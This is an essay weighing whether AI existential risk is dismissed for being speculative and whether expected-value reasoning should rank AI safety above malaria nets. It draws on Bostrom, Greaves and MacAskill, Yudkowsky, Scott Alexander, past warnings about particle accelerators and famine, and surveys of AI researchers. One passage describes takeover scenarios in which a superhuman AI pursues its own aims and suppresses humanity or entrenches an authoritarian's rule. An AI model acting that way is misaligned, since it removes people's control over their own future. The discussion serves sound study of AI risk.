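# Speculative Stakes and Present Needs: Is AI Risk Dismissed Because It Is Speculative, and Should Expected Value Decide?

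## The dispute, and how expected value works

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A number of computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies take this possibility seriously. Many others, including some who have studied the arguments closely, do not, and would rather money and attention went to harms that are already here.

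People who worry about AI risk often say that doubters dismiss it because they dismiss speculative ideas in general. A speculative claim rests mainly on argument or extrapolation, because nobody has observed the event it describes. Many who worry about AI risk also argue that when the stakes are as vast as humanity's survival, even an uncertain chance of protecting it should come before the certain needs of people alive today. Critics answer that this argument repeats Pascal's wager, with humanity's future in place of heaven.

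### Two claims that can come apart

Good enough interviews could settle the diagnosis, which is about why people believe what they do, but not the priority claim, which is about how anyone ought to spend scarce money. Even if every doubter dismissed AI risk because it is speculative, the priority claim could still be false, since people often reach correct conclusions for poor reasons.

The diagnosis could also be wrong while the priority claim is true. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, offers a rival explanation of the neglect, which is that many people have not yet taken in how the situation has changed and so do not think the future is at risk. If that is the main reason, the diagnosis is wrong, because people cannot dismiss an idea as speculative if they have not considered it.

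Actual critics fit the diagnosis only loosely. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert interviewed Thorstad, a Vanderbilt University philosopher who had spent three years at an Oxford institute where half his job was to work on these questions. He thinks that existential risk is not very high. He complains that the most speculative ideas around it, such as self-replicating space probes and stars harnessed to run digital minds, lack the kind of evidence that impressed him in charitable work on poverty and disease. That complaint sounds like the diagnosis, but he has written papers setting out his reasons, and he credits the same community with warning about pandemics before COVID. He also distinguishes whether an action does good from whether it is the best thing to do, and the priority claim requires it to be the best.

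People can reject the priority claim without ignoring AI. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their case does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. They argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the longtermist argument. That argument, in their view, implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

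### Credence and expected value

A credence is the degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a person has in a claim. Take a homeowner with a $300,000 house and a credence of 0.001, or one in a thousand, that it will burn down this year. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the homeowner who goes without insurance, and counting only dollars, the sum is:

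(0.001 × −$300,000) + (0.999 × $0) = −$300

An insurer offers full cover for $400, which is $100 more than the expected loss in dollars, and makes its money from the difference. The homeowner may still be right to buy the policy, because losing a home can be far more than 750 times as bad as losing $400. If the family would count the fire as a loss of $600,000, on a scale where small sums count at face value, the expected loss doubles to $600 and the policy is worth buying. So "value" here means how good or bad an outcome is, and someone has to supply a scale for it before anyone can calculate an expected value.

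Spending on AI risk is more like buying a sprinkler than buying insurance, because it changes the chance that the house burns down, while insurance only pays out afterward. The baseline risk is the probability that the disaster happens if nobody does anything further about it, here 1 in 1,000. The probability of making a difference is the chance that this purchase averts a disaster that would otherwise have happened. If the sprinkler would put out one in ten of the fires that would otherwise destroy the house, that probability is a tenth of the baseline risk, or 1 in 10,000. Counting dollars again, the sprinkler is worth $30 a year. The two probabilities are easy to confuse, but a high baseline risk does not make a purchase worthwhile if the purchase does little or nothing to reduce it.

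Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes two standard arguments for ranking actions by expected value. The first is that over a long enough series of independent risky choices, a person who always maximises expected value will almost certainly end up ahead of a person who follows some other rule. For example, an insurer with 100,000 such houses can expect about 100 fires a year, and its average loss will be close to $300 a house. The second is a family of theorems showing that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, that person can be described as maximising the expected value of something.

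Neither argument fully supports the priority claim. An insurer can rely on losses averaging out over many houses, but humanity is like a single house that can burn down only once. The theorems guarantee some scale of value, but not one on which a million lives count exactly a million times as much as one, which has to come from ethics. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that far-future effects matter most in today's most important decisions. They openly adopt adding up welfare across everyone who ever lives as a working assumption, and argue that their case survives several ways of relaxing it.

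The same addition explains why existential catastrophes are treated as a separate category. Pierson and Gibert cite the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the wars was much greater, because survivors can rebuild and have descendants, while extinction prevents all future generations from existing.

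The other half of the definition covers bad futures that become permanent. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could lock in such a future. In one, a system far more capable than humans takes over to pursue its own aims and eliminates or permanently suppresses them. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses such a system to crush all opposition, then hands power to a successor machine that keeps the leader's ideology in place indefinitely. The second world might be full of people, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe because they could never escape it.

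### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet at any positive probability that God exists. In the table, *p* is the credence that God exists, *c* is the finite loss from living a devout life, and *f* is whatever finite outcome an unbeliever gets if God exists.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
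|---|---|---|
| **Believe** | infinite reward | −*c* |
| **Do not believe** | *f* | 0 |

The expected value of belief is (*p* × ∞) − (1 − *p*) × *c*. The expected value of unbelief is *p* × *f*, which is finite. The infinite payoff in the top left cell decides the comparison. Half of infinity is infinite, and so is a billionth of it, so the size of *p* doesn't matter as long as it is above zero. The result is still infinite after subtracting (1 − *p*) × *c*, for any finite *c*. Someone who thinks God almost certainly exists therefore gets the same answer as someone who puts the chance at one in a trillion. Within the rules of expected value, only a credence of exactly zero avoids this answer.

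Tarsney lists this among the places where expected value goes wrong, along with some stranger results. If two actions each carry some chance of an infinite reward and no chance of an infinite loss, their expected values are equal, even if one chance is far greater. A lifetime of prayer is then no better than resolving to pray if a coin lands heads fifty times in a row. If an action also carries a chance of infinite loss, its expected value is undefined, as would happen if some other god punished Pascal's believers (the many-gods objection).

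When the stakes are finite, the probability always affects the expected value. If the probability is divided by ten, the prize must be ten times as large to give the same result. This distinguishes Pascal's argument, which relies on an infinite reward, from any argument about the human future, which is very large but not infinite. However, a person can still name a finite prize large enough to outweigh any given improbability. Pascal's mugging works this way, with someone demanding a small payment for a minute chance of an enormous good.

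### Bostrom's calculation

The best-known finite version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He starts with an estimate that a civilisation originating on Earth could in future support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, a one followed by fifty-two zeros. He then supposes that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The calculation has three steps.

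1. A 1 per cent credence in 10^52 lives gives 10^52 × 10^−2 = 10^50 expected lives. The other 99 per cent counts for nothing, which is generous to the sceptic.
2. One billionth is 10^−9 and one percentage point is 10^−2, so the reduction in risk is 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20. That is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads sixty-six times in a row.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives.

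Bostrom's printed answer is different. In the sentence Tarsney quotes, the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20, lives. A reader asked about the mismatch on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The replies in the thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, agreed with the reader that Bostrom's inputs give a figure ten billion times larger than the one he printed.

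The slip works against his own case, so it doesn't undermine his conclusion. But it shows how little the conclusion depends on getting the numbers right, since the figure was too low by ten orders of magnitude and the recommendation was the same. If the reduction in risk were a million times smaller again, the answer would still be 10^24 lives, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Supporters see this as robustness. Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, given the scale of the possible catastrophes, anything that lowers their probability by even a tiny amount "could plausibly score very highly". Tarsney finds the same feature troubling because it seems to require people to give up enormous and likely good in the present for a chance that is practically nil. He does not think it irrational to take the long shot, but his intuition is that people may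 also decline it.

### The billion-dollar choice

Bostrom picked his number for the reduction in risk for effect, and no one had offered to achieve it at a stated price. A fairer test needs a price and a probability that somebody is prepared to defend. Suppose a donor has one billion dollars to spend either on malaria nets or on reducing existential risk from AI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper presents nearly the same contrast, between near-certain help for many people now and a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

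For the nets, the input is the cost of saving a life. GiveWell (2021), a charity evaluator, estimates this at $5,500 on a page last updated in November 2025. The figure is an average over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. Greaves and MacAskill used about $4,000 in 2021. Delivering a net to a household costs about $6, so $5,500 pays for about nine hundred nets, which on average save one life.

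A billion dollars is more than three times GiveWell's largest grant so far, which is $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)*, 2026). GiveWell estimates that 8.4 per cent of children there die before the age of five and that malaria contributes to around 56 per cent of those deaths. It expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each, which is cheaper than average because malaria kills so many children in the country. GiveWell says in *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* (August 2026) that its grants this year, across all programmes, may approach or exceed $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the benefits of nets grow in proportion to the money, even at very large sums. But GiveWell expects returns to fall as funding rises, because it funds the most cost-effective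 opportunities first, so the last of the billion would probably avert deaths at more than $5,500 each.

These lives are not strictly certain to be saved either. GiveWell's figures are also expected values, and its 75th-percentile estimate of the Congo grant's cost-effectiveness is nearly four times its 25th-percentile estimate. But GiveWell can check its figures against results. When it analysed survey data from the Congo for 2023–24, it found that earlier net campaigns had cut malaria and child deaths by about as much as it had predicted.

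The AI calculation works the same way as the sprinkler one. Greaves and MacAskill estimate at least a 0.1 per cent chance that, over the coming century, AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. On these estimates, the spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.001 × 0.01) of preventing a catastrophe. That is about as likely as tossing sixteen or seventeen heads in a row, compared with sixty-six for Bostrom's probability.

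They intend both factors as lower bounds, and they admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide them. For the baseline risk they can point to surveys of experts, who tend to give higher estimates. For the 1 per cent they cite no survey or trial. That figure also depends on how little was being spent at the time. In 2021 they wrote that the only major foundation with a focus on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it, so a billion dollars would have transformed the field. They call this neglect crucial to their argument. Pierson and Gibert report that the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, increased its grants across all global catastrophic risks by 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. In a better-funded field, the next billion probably buys less.

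The two inputs are also in different units. GiveWell's is the cost of saving a life, while Greaves and MacAskill's is only a probability. To convert that probability into lives, the donor has to decide whether to count only the people alive when a catastrophe happens or also everyone who would have lived after them.

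## What makes an idea speculative, and when reluctance is reasonable

The word "speculative" covers at least five complaints, and people who use it against AI risk rarely say which one they mean. The simplest is that nobody has seen the predicted harm happen. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses existential risk on this ground. It compares the usual scenarios with events from 2023 to 2025 and finds that AI systems have shown no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness of their own and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. This complaint can go out of date quickly, because it depends on observations so far. It also applies to every possible cause of human extinction, because people can't have observed their own extinction.

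Another complaint is that the argument is too long. In 1999, physicists were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a lump of a hypothetical kind of nuclear matter that could convert everything it touched. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent listed what such a disaster would require:

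1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Some strangelets with a negative charge are stable.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce them.
4. A strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in ordinary matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction.

If each of five steps has a 1 in 10 chance, given the steps before it, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000. If each has a 9 in 10 chance, the chance of all five is 59 per cent. A long argument is therefore suspect only when its steps are weak, and it also matters whether the same outcome could come about in other ways.

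The remaining complaints are that an idea is strange, far off in time, or improbable. An idea can also have one of these traits without the others. Moving clocks run slow, which is strange, yet navigation satellites correct for it every day. The Sun will burn out in about five billion years, which is far off but close to certain. Winning a lottery jackpot is improbable, but people don't call it speculative, because anyone can calculate the odds from the number of tickets.

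The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful definition in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a risk speculative if people are unsure whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because better measurements would show whether the asteroid was on course to hit. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, speculative in the same way as the asteroid.

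In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the distinction. Forecasters also disagree sharply about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 per cent, and two teams of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed by a factor of ten. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but sees only a difference of degree. The objection is fair, though the definition has one useful consequence. If research could settle whether a risk is real, calling the risk speculative is a reason to fund that research.

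### Four ways to take an idea seriously

"Taking seriously" is just as vague. A donor with a billion dollars for malaria nets or AI risk could take AI risk seriously in four ways. She could pay a few researchers to check the arguments about AI. She could give those arguments a real credence, say 3 per cent. She could move some of the money to AI, or she could give AI all of it and the nets nothing. People often do one of these without the others. For example, a homeowner who buys a smoke alarm doesn't expect a fire, and an astronomer who is sure that the Sun will die does nothing about it.

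An objection to one of these responses may not apply to the others. The strangeness of an idea might make the donor less confident in it, but it is a poor reason to refuse to investigate when doing so costs little. How far off a risk is affects when to act, but is little evidence of whether the claim is true. If nobody can estimate the probability, ranking AI against nets by expected value looks unwise, but research looks more attractive. And if nets save more lives per dollar, AI should not come first, even if the risk is 10 per cent.

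Narayanan and Kapoor take a mixed position. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no foundation, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore reject policies that rest on those estimates, such as restricting powerful AI to a few licensed developers. But they want governments to fund research on risks, monitor how people use AI, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. The AI Futures Project reads them as telling policymakers not to focus on speculative risks at all. That reading goes too far, although much of the research Narayanan and Kapoor want concerns questions that matter most if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

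### The case against reluctance

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, discusses the habit of judging a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble familiar things. He calls this the absurdity heuristic. It usually works, as when people doubt that an object will fall upward, but he describes three situations in which it misleads them.

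In the first case, known laws give a different answer. Anyone who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should believe the result before seeing the balloon rise. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1913 the inventor Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge, in part for telling investors that he would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic. In the second case, indirect evidence contradicts a rule of thumb, as when people reject studies that find no benefit from extra medical spending because they take it for granted that medicine cures. In the third case, familiar surface patterns don't stay stable for long enough. Yudkowsky thinks this is true of the future in general over about fifty years.

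He goes further and claims that over the last few centuries people would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" than by calling ideas absurd. A commenter objected that events which once looked absurd and then happened are a self-selected sample, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half came close.

A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose one in ten absurd-sounding claims comes true, and each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of ten such claims.

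| What the forecaster gives each claim | Score over ten claims, one of them true |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent ("I don't know") | 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001 |
| 1 per cent | 0.99^9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.009 |
| 1 in a million | ≈ 0.000001 |

Someone who says 1 per cent is ten times too sceptical but still does about nine times better than someone who professes ignorance. Someone who says one in a million does about a thousand times worse than the person who professes ignorance. So Yudkowsky is right about people who call an idea "absurd" and mean that it is almost certainly false, while his commenter is right about people who mean only that they would bet heavily against it.

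Many dismissals have little to do with probability. After newspapers illustrated reports of a new Cambridge project on existential risk with red-eyed robots, the Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* sorted the reasons people call an idea silly into four kinds. An idea is epistemically silly if it seems false, contrary to common sense or without credible support, and practically silly if knowing whether it is true would change nothing for the listener. It is socially silly if discussing it would make the listener look foolish, and politically silly if it would upset the listener's community or its sacred values. Only the epistemic kind bears on whether the idea is true, and even there people tend to judge by appearance.

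The post compares an asteroid whose chance of hitting Earth is disputed with a proposal to study the global risk from summoning demons. Most people would pay astronomers to settle the dispute about the asteroid, and nobody would spend an hour studying the demons. The post argues that the effort spent checking an idea should depend on its prior probability, its importance if true, and the later effort that checking would save. Many people treat AI risk as no more worth studying than the demons before they ask any expert. The post calls this overconfident because intuition is unreliable outside past experience.

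Using the demon example also means accepting that some ideas deserve no attention, which leaves the question of how improbable a risk must be before we can ignore it. A commenter suggested ignoring any risk below 1 in 7 billion a year, because even a disaster that killed everyone would then mean less than one expected death a year. But it is hard to know that a risk is that small. If each argument for safety is 99.9 per cent reliable, three independent arguments leave a 1 in a billion chance that all are wrong, which is still above the threshold, so we would need four.

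In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher who helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, turns the same thought into a principle of risk management. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Human extinction would be about as bad as failures get, and some leading AI scientists warn that AI could cause it, though others disagree. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the risk aside. He compares this with a hospital emergency room, which accepts many false alarms about heart attacks to miss very few real ones.

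His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, warned six months ahead that the seals could fail and cause loss of life. The night before the January 1986 launch, with freezing weather forecast, they spent hours arguing for a delay. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to the engineers' estimate.

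The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. The Thiokol engineers had first-hand knowledge of the seals, and Price admits that no AI scientist has such knowledge of a machine that does not yet exist. Delaying the launch would also have done little harm. And *Challenger* is famous because the warning came true, so we can't learn from it how often engineers raise false alarms.

Another difficulty is how low Price sets the bar. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude ceiling for the risk from AI. With eight billion people alive, a risk of that size still amounts to 800 expected deaths. To show that AI falls below it, a sceptic would have to be more than 99.99999 per cent sure, and no argument about a new technology can justify that much confidence. Taken strictly, the burden of proof could never be met for any invention that a credible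 person said threatened the species. Price anticipates a version of this worry and answers that decision-makers have to rely on experts to screen the claims, and that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His principle is a good reason to investigate AI risk, but it does not settle what credence to hold afterward or how much to spend.

### The case for reluctance

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concludes that he cannot judge arguments about ancient history and should side with the professors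 instead of trying.

If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, and a sensible person keeps the credence they started with. Alexander thinks most people can't tell the two apart on most subjects, and that refusing to believe anything "weird" protects them from swindlers and demagogues. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until trials and reviews have accumulated, since a large share of medical findings turn out to be wrong.

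However, he trusts his own reasoning in most fields, and he grants that only people without this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. He also overstates his conclusion when he says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the crank is right. Keeping a prior credence leaves it at zero only for someone who had already ruled the idea out. Deferring to the professors also works better for the Bronze Age, where they largely agree, than for AI, where it leaves a person uncertain because, as Price notes, major figures stand on both sides.

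The forum post *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to find the reasoning behind the gut reaction. Human prosperity has grown for some 12,000 years, so a forecast of extinction has to overcome a very long trend. Clever theories often fail in ways their inventors did not foresee. People who warn of catastrophe gain donations and status if others believe them, so a listener should discount what they say. The post also treats a resemblance to science fiction as a warning sign. People hear about an idea either because it is good or because it makes a good story, so an idea that makes a good story could have spread without being good.

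These are real considerations, but the first, which is the main support for the sceptic's optimism, is shaky. Commenters pointed out that economic output could keep growing after machines had replaced people, and that the growth curve in the post stops giving meaningful predictions in 2047. Another commenter argued that such rules of thumb help people decide whether to look at an argument, but that people should mostly set them aside once they have looked. The post's author agrees that all the arguments have flaws. In the discussion he says he would put the risk at about 99 per cent if he accepted Yudkowsky's model of AI progress, and at 60 per cent after allowing for the ways theories fail. The ridicule argument, as used by the person who formalised it, lowers a credence but leaves it far from zero.

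Another kind of reluctance concerns ethics more than forecasting. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Cotra, a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared moral argument to a train to crazy town. Each stop is a conclusion that follows from the last and is harder to accept. Some passengers get off before the stop at which reducing existential risk matters more than everything else. Longtermists stay on, and may face stranger conclusions further along.

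The passengers who get off object to giving up all their other goals for one line of philosophy, and they can do so without finding a mistake in it. Their objection is to putting AI first, not to giving it a lower priority. Open Philanthropy itself diversified across several worldviews, including longtermism and concern for people alive now and for animals. A donor who reasoned this way might divide the billion dollars between nets and AI. The weakness of the image is that it offers no rule for choosing a stop, so a passenger could get off wherever the ride becomes inconvenient.

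### One sound argument in a hundred

Suppose that 1 in 100 persuasive arguments for extraordinary conclusions is sound, and that a reader has no way to tell which. Faced with a new one, the reader is right to disbelieve it, and will be right about 99 times in 100. But the reader should still hold a credence of at least 1 per cent in the conclusion. It may be slightly higher, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion:

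credence = (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × chance that the claim is true anyway)

If the claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true anyway, the total is 1.01 per cent.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, shows that a persuasive argument can greatly raise the credence a claim deserves and still leave disbelief reasonable. Suppose that 100 of a million extraordinary claims are true, and that 99 per cent of the true claims and 1 per cent of the false ones attract a persuasive argument. Then 99 true claims and 9,999 false ones have persuasive arguments, so just under 1 in 100 of the claims with persuasive arguments is true. The argument has raised the credence about a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000, but the claim is still probably false.

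Alexander's case differs only in how often false claims attract persuasive arguments. If they do so as often as true claims, the credence stays at 1 in 10,000. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how much easier it is to argue well for a true claim than for a false one, which surely varies by field. The difference should be much larger in engineering, where calculations can fail a test, than in ancient history or forecasts about machines that nobody has built. Whether anyone should base their spending on a credence as rough as 1 per cent is a separate question.

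### Three earlier warnings

Investigation has worked well for asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. By 2011 it had done so, and none of those it found was on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2022 it flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which showed that people can push such an object. Further observations of YR4 reduced the estimated chance of a hit from 2 per cent to practically nothing within weeks. That did not make the earlier estimate a mistake, since it already implied a 98 per cent chance of a miss. Astronomers could keep tracking YR4 without believing that it would hit.

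**Nuclear tests and particle accelerators.** In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and later insisted that there had never been any chance of it. The probability people usually cite is second-hand. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would have stopped it if the chance had come out above roughly three in a million. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller also found that such a fire would die out, but added that the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and recommended further work. By then several bombs had exploded. The atmosphere did not burn, but bomb designers did make serious mistakes. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test released about 15 megatons instead of the expected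 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the scare over the RHIC accelerator began in 1999, when the physicist Frank Wilczek replied to a letter about black holes there. He called that danger not credible but mentioned strangelets as "a speculative but quite respectable possibility", though he thought a disaster implausible. Newspapers took up the story, and Wilczek and three other physicists conducted an official review. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found the scenarios "firmly excluded by compelling arguments". A second paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, concluded beyond reasonable doubt that the collisions posed no danger, but granted that a critic can always invent a special hypothesis to escape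 the argument.

Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments were generally regarded as convincing, but he objected to the additional bounds on the risk that physicists had drawn from the survival of the Moon and stars. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) recalls meeting resistance when he pointed out that a bound of 2 in 100,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive. The bound was an upper limit, not a best estimate, but it offered little reassurance. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) reports that the official reviewers later gave up trying to say what level of risk was acceptable. They also acknowledged that strangelets with particular unlucky properties could invalidate all the bounds from observation.

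The dispute left behind a better method. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) divides the chance of disaster into the part that remains if the safety argument is sound and the part that comes from its being flawed:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

A physicist may calculate that disaster is almost impossible if the safety argument is sound, but the risk from a flawed argument can still make up most of the total. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments as good as the one for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, has a serious flaw. It considers it overly bold, without further argument, to put the chance of disaster given a flaw below 0.15 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 1.5 in 10 million, or about 1,000 expected deaths at the world's 2008 population. *Judicial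 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of a flawed assessment higher, at something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. One physicist had spoken of disaster probabilities below 10^−40, a figure that means little if the reasoning behind it has even a 1 in a million chance of being wrong. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) gives an example of such an error, reporting that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's grounds for ruling out black holes.

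RHIC began collisions in 2000. By the time the LHC was ready, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) could use RHIC's data to strengthen the case against strangelets, and it found no basis for concern. Neither machine has harmed anyone outside its own site. The physicists predicted this, but anyone should have expected the same outcome even if the risk was 2 in 100,000, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

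In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. He gave no probability and wrote as if the outcome were settled. A year earlier, in *Famine 1975!*, William and Paul Paddock had proposed that the United States allocate food aid by triage, giving none to countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

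Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed people in the 1970s, but the toll was in the low millions at most. The world's population grew by about 700 million over the decade. New varieties of wheat and rice were already spreading when the books appeared, and India's harvests grew faster than its population.

The famine warning was the least speculative of the three by most of the five complaints. Famines had happened many times, the argument was short, the predicted date was close and nothing about the warning sounded strange. A reader who trusted the absurdity heuristic would have believed Ehrlich and dismissed the asteroid hunters. Ehrlich's mistake was to be certain, and the Paddocks' was to set priorities that depended on that certainty. Fear of hunger was still a good reason to breed better crops, and the people who did so helped make the forecast false.

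### Why the list gives no base rate

Three warnings without a catastrophe are too few to support a sceptic's conclusion that such warnings fail. Even if the three had been drawn at random, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with as many as 63 per cent of such warnings coming true. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 comes true would take about 300 warnings without a catastrophe.

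These examples are famous cases with known outcomes, not a random sample, and choosing others would change how many of the warnings proved right. The AI Futures Project prefers the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some commentators still thought a global disaster unlikely because it required the virus to spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan, and nobody had yet shown that it would. The group concedes that a critic could answer with the Halley's Comet scare of 1910. It replies that it only wants people to stop treating deep uncertainty as proof of safety. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how often such warnings prove right either.

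A warning that people heed can also look like a false alarm afterward, as the famine forecasts partly do. The list could also never include a correct warning of human extinction, because no one would be left to add it.

False alarms are hard to define, even in a systematic search. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a health or environmental risk that wasn't real. They judged only four to be false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

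But they counted a case only if a government had regulated the risk and later evidence gave high confidence that it did not exist. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism does not count, because no government acted on it. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that people ignored. Their sample cannot support this, because they started from accusations of overreaction, mostly from a handful of books and articles, rather than from all warnings. To measure how often warnings come true, someone would have to record them as people make them, including the forgettable ones, and fix the scoring rules before the outcomes are known.

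## Whether reluctance explains the dismissal of AI risk

Reluctance to act on speculative ideas can be reasonable, but it may not be why people dismiss AI risk. If it is, we would expect those people to dismiss other dangers that nobody has observed, to object more to the kind of argument behind the worry than to its premises, and to change their minds once some of the predicted harm happens. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and forecasting projects run for other purposes, so it tests these expectations only roughly.

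### How many people dismiss it

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

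The most quoted question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave a chance of 10 per cent or more, so most of them don't dismiss the risk, if dismissing it means putting it near zero.

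The respondents do worry more about other risks, such as AI-assisted falsehoods, which 83 per cent thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure for powerful AI with badly set goals was 46 per cent. Most respondents (72 per cent) wanted more safety research, but they were divided on the pace of AI progress. When asked what would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose faster progress and another 34 per cent chose slower progress.

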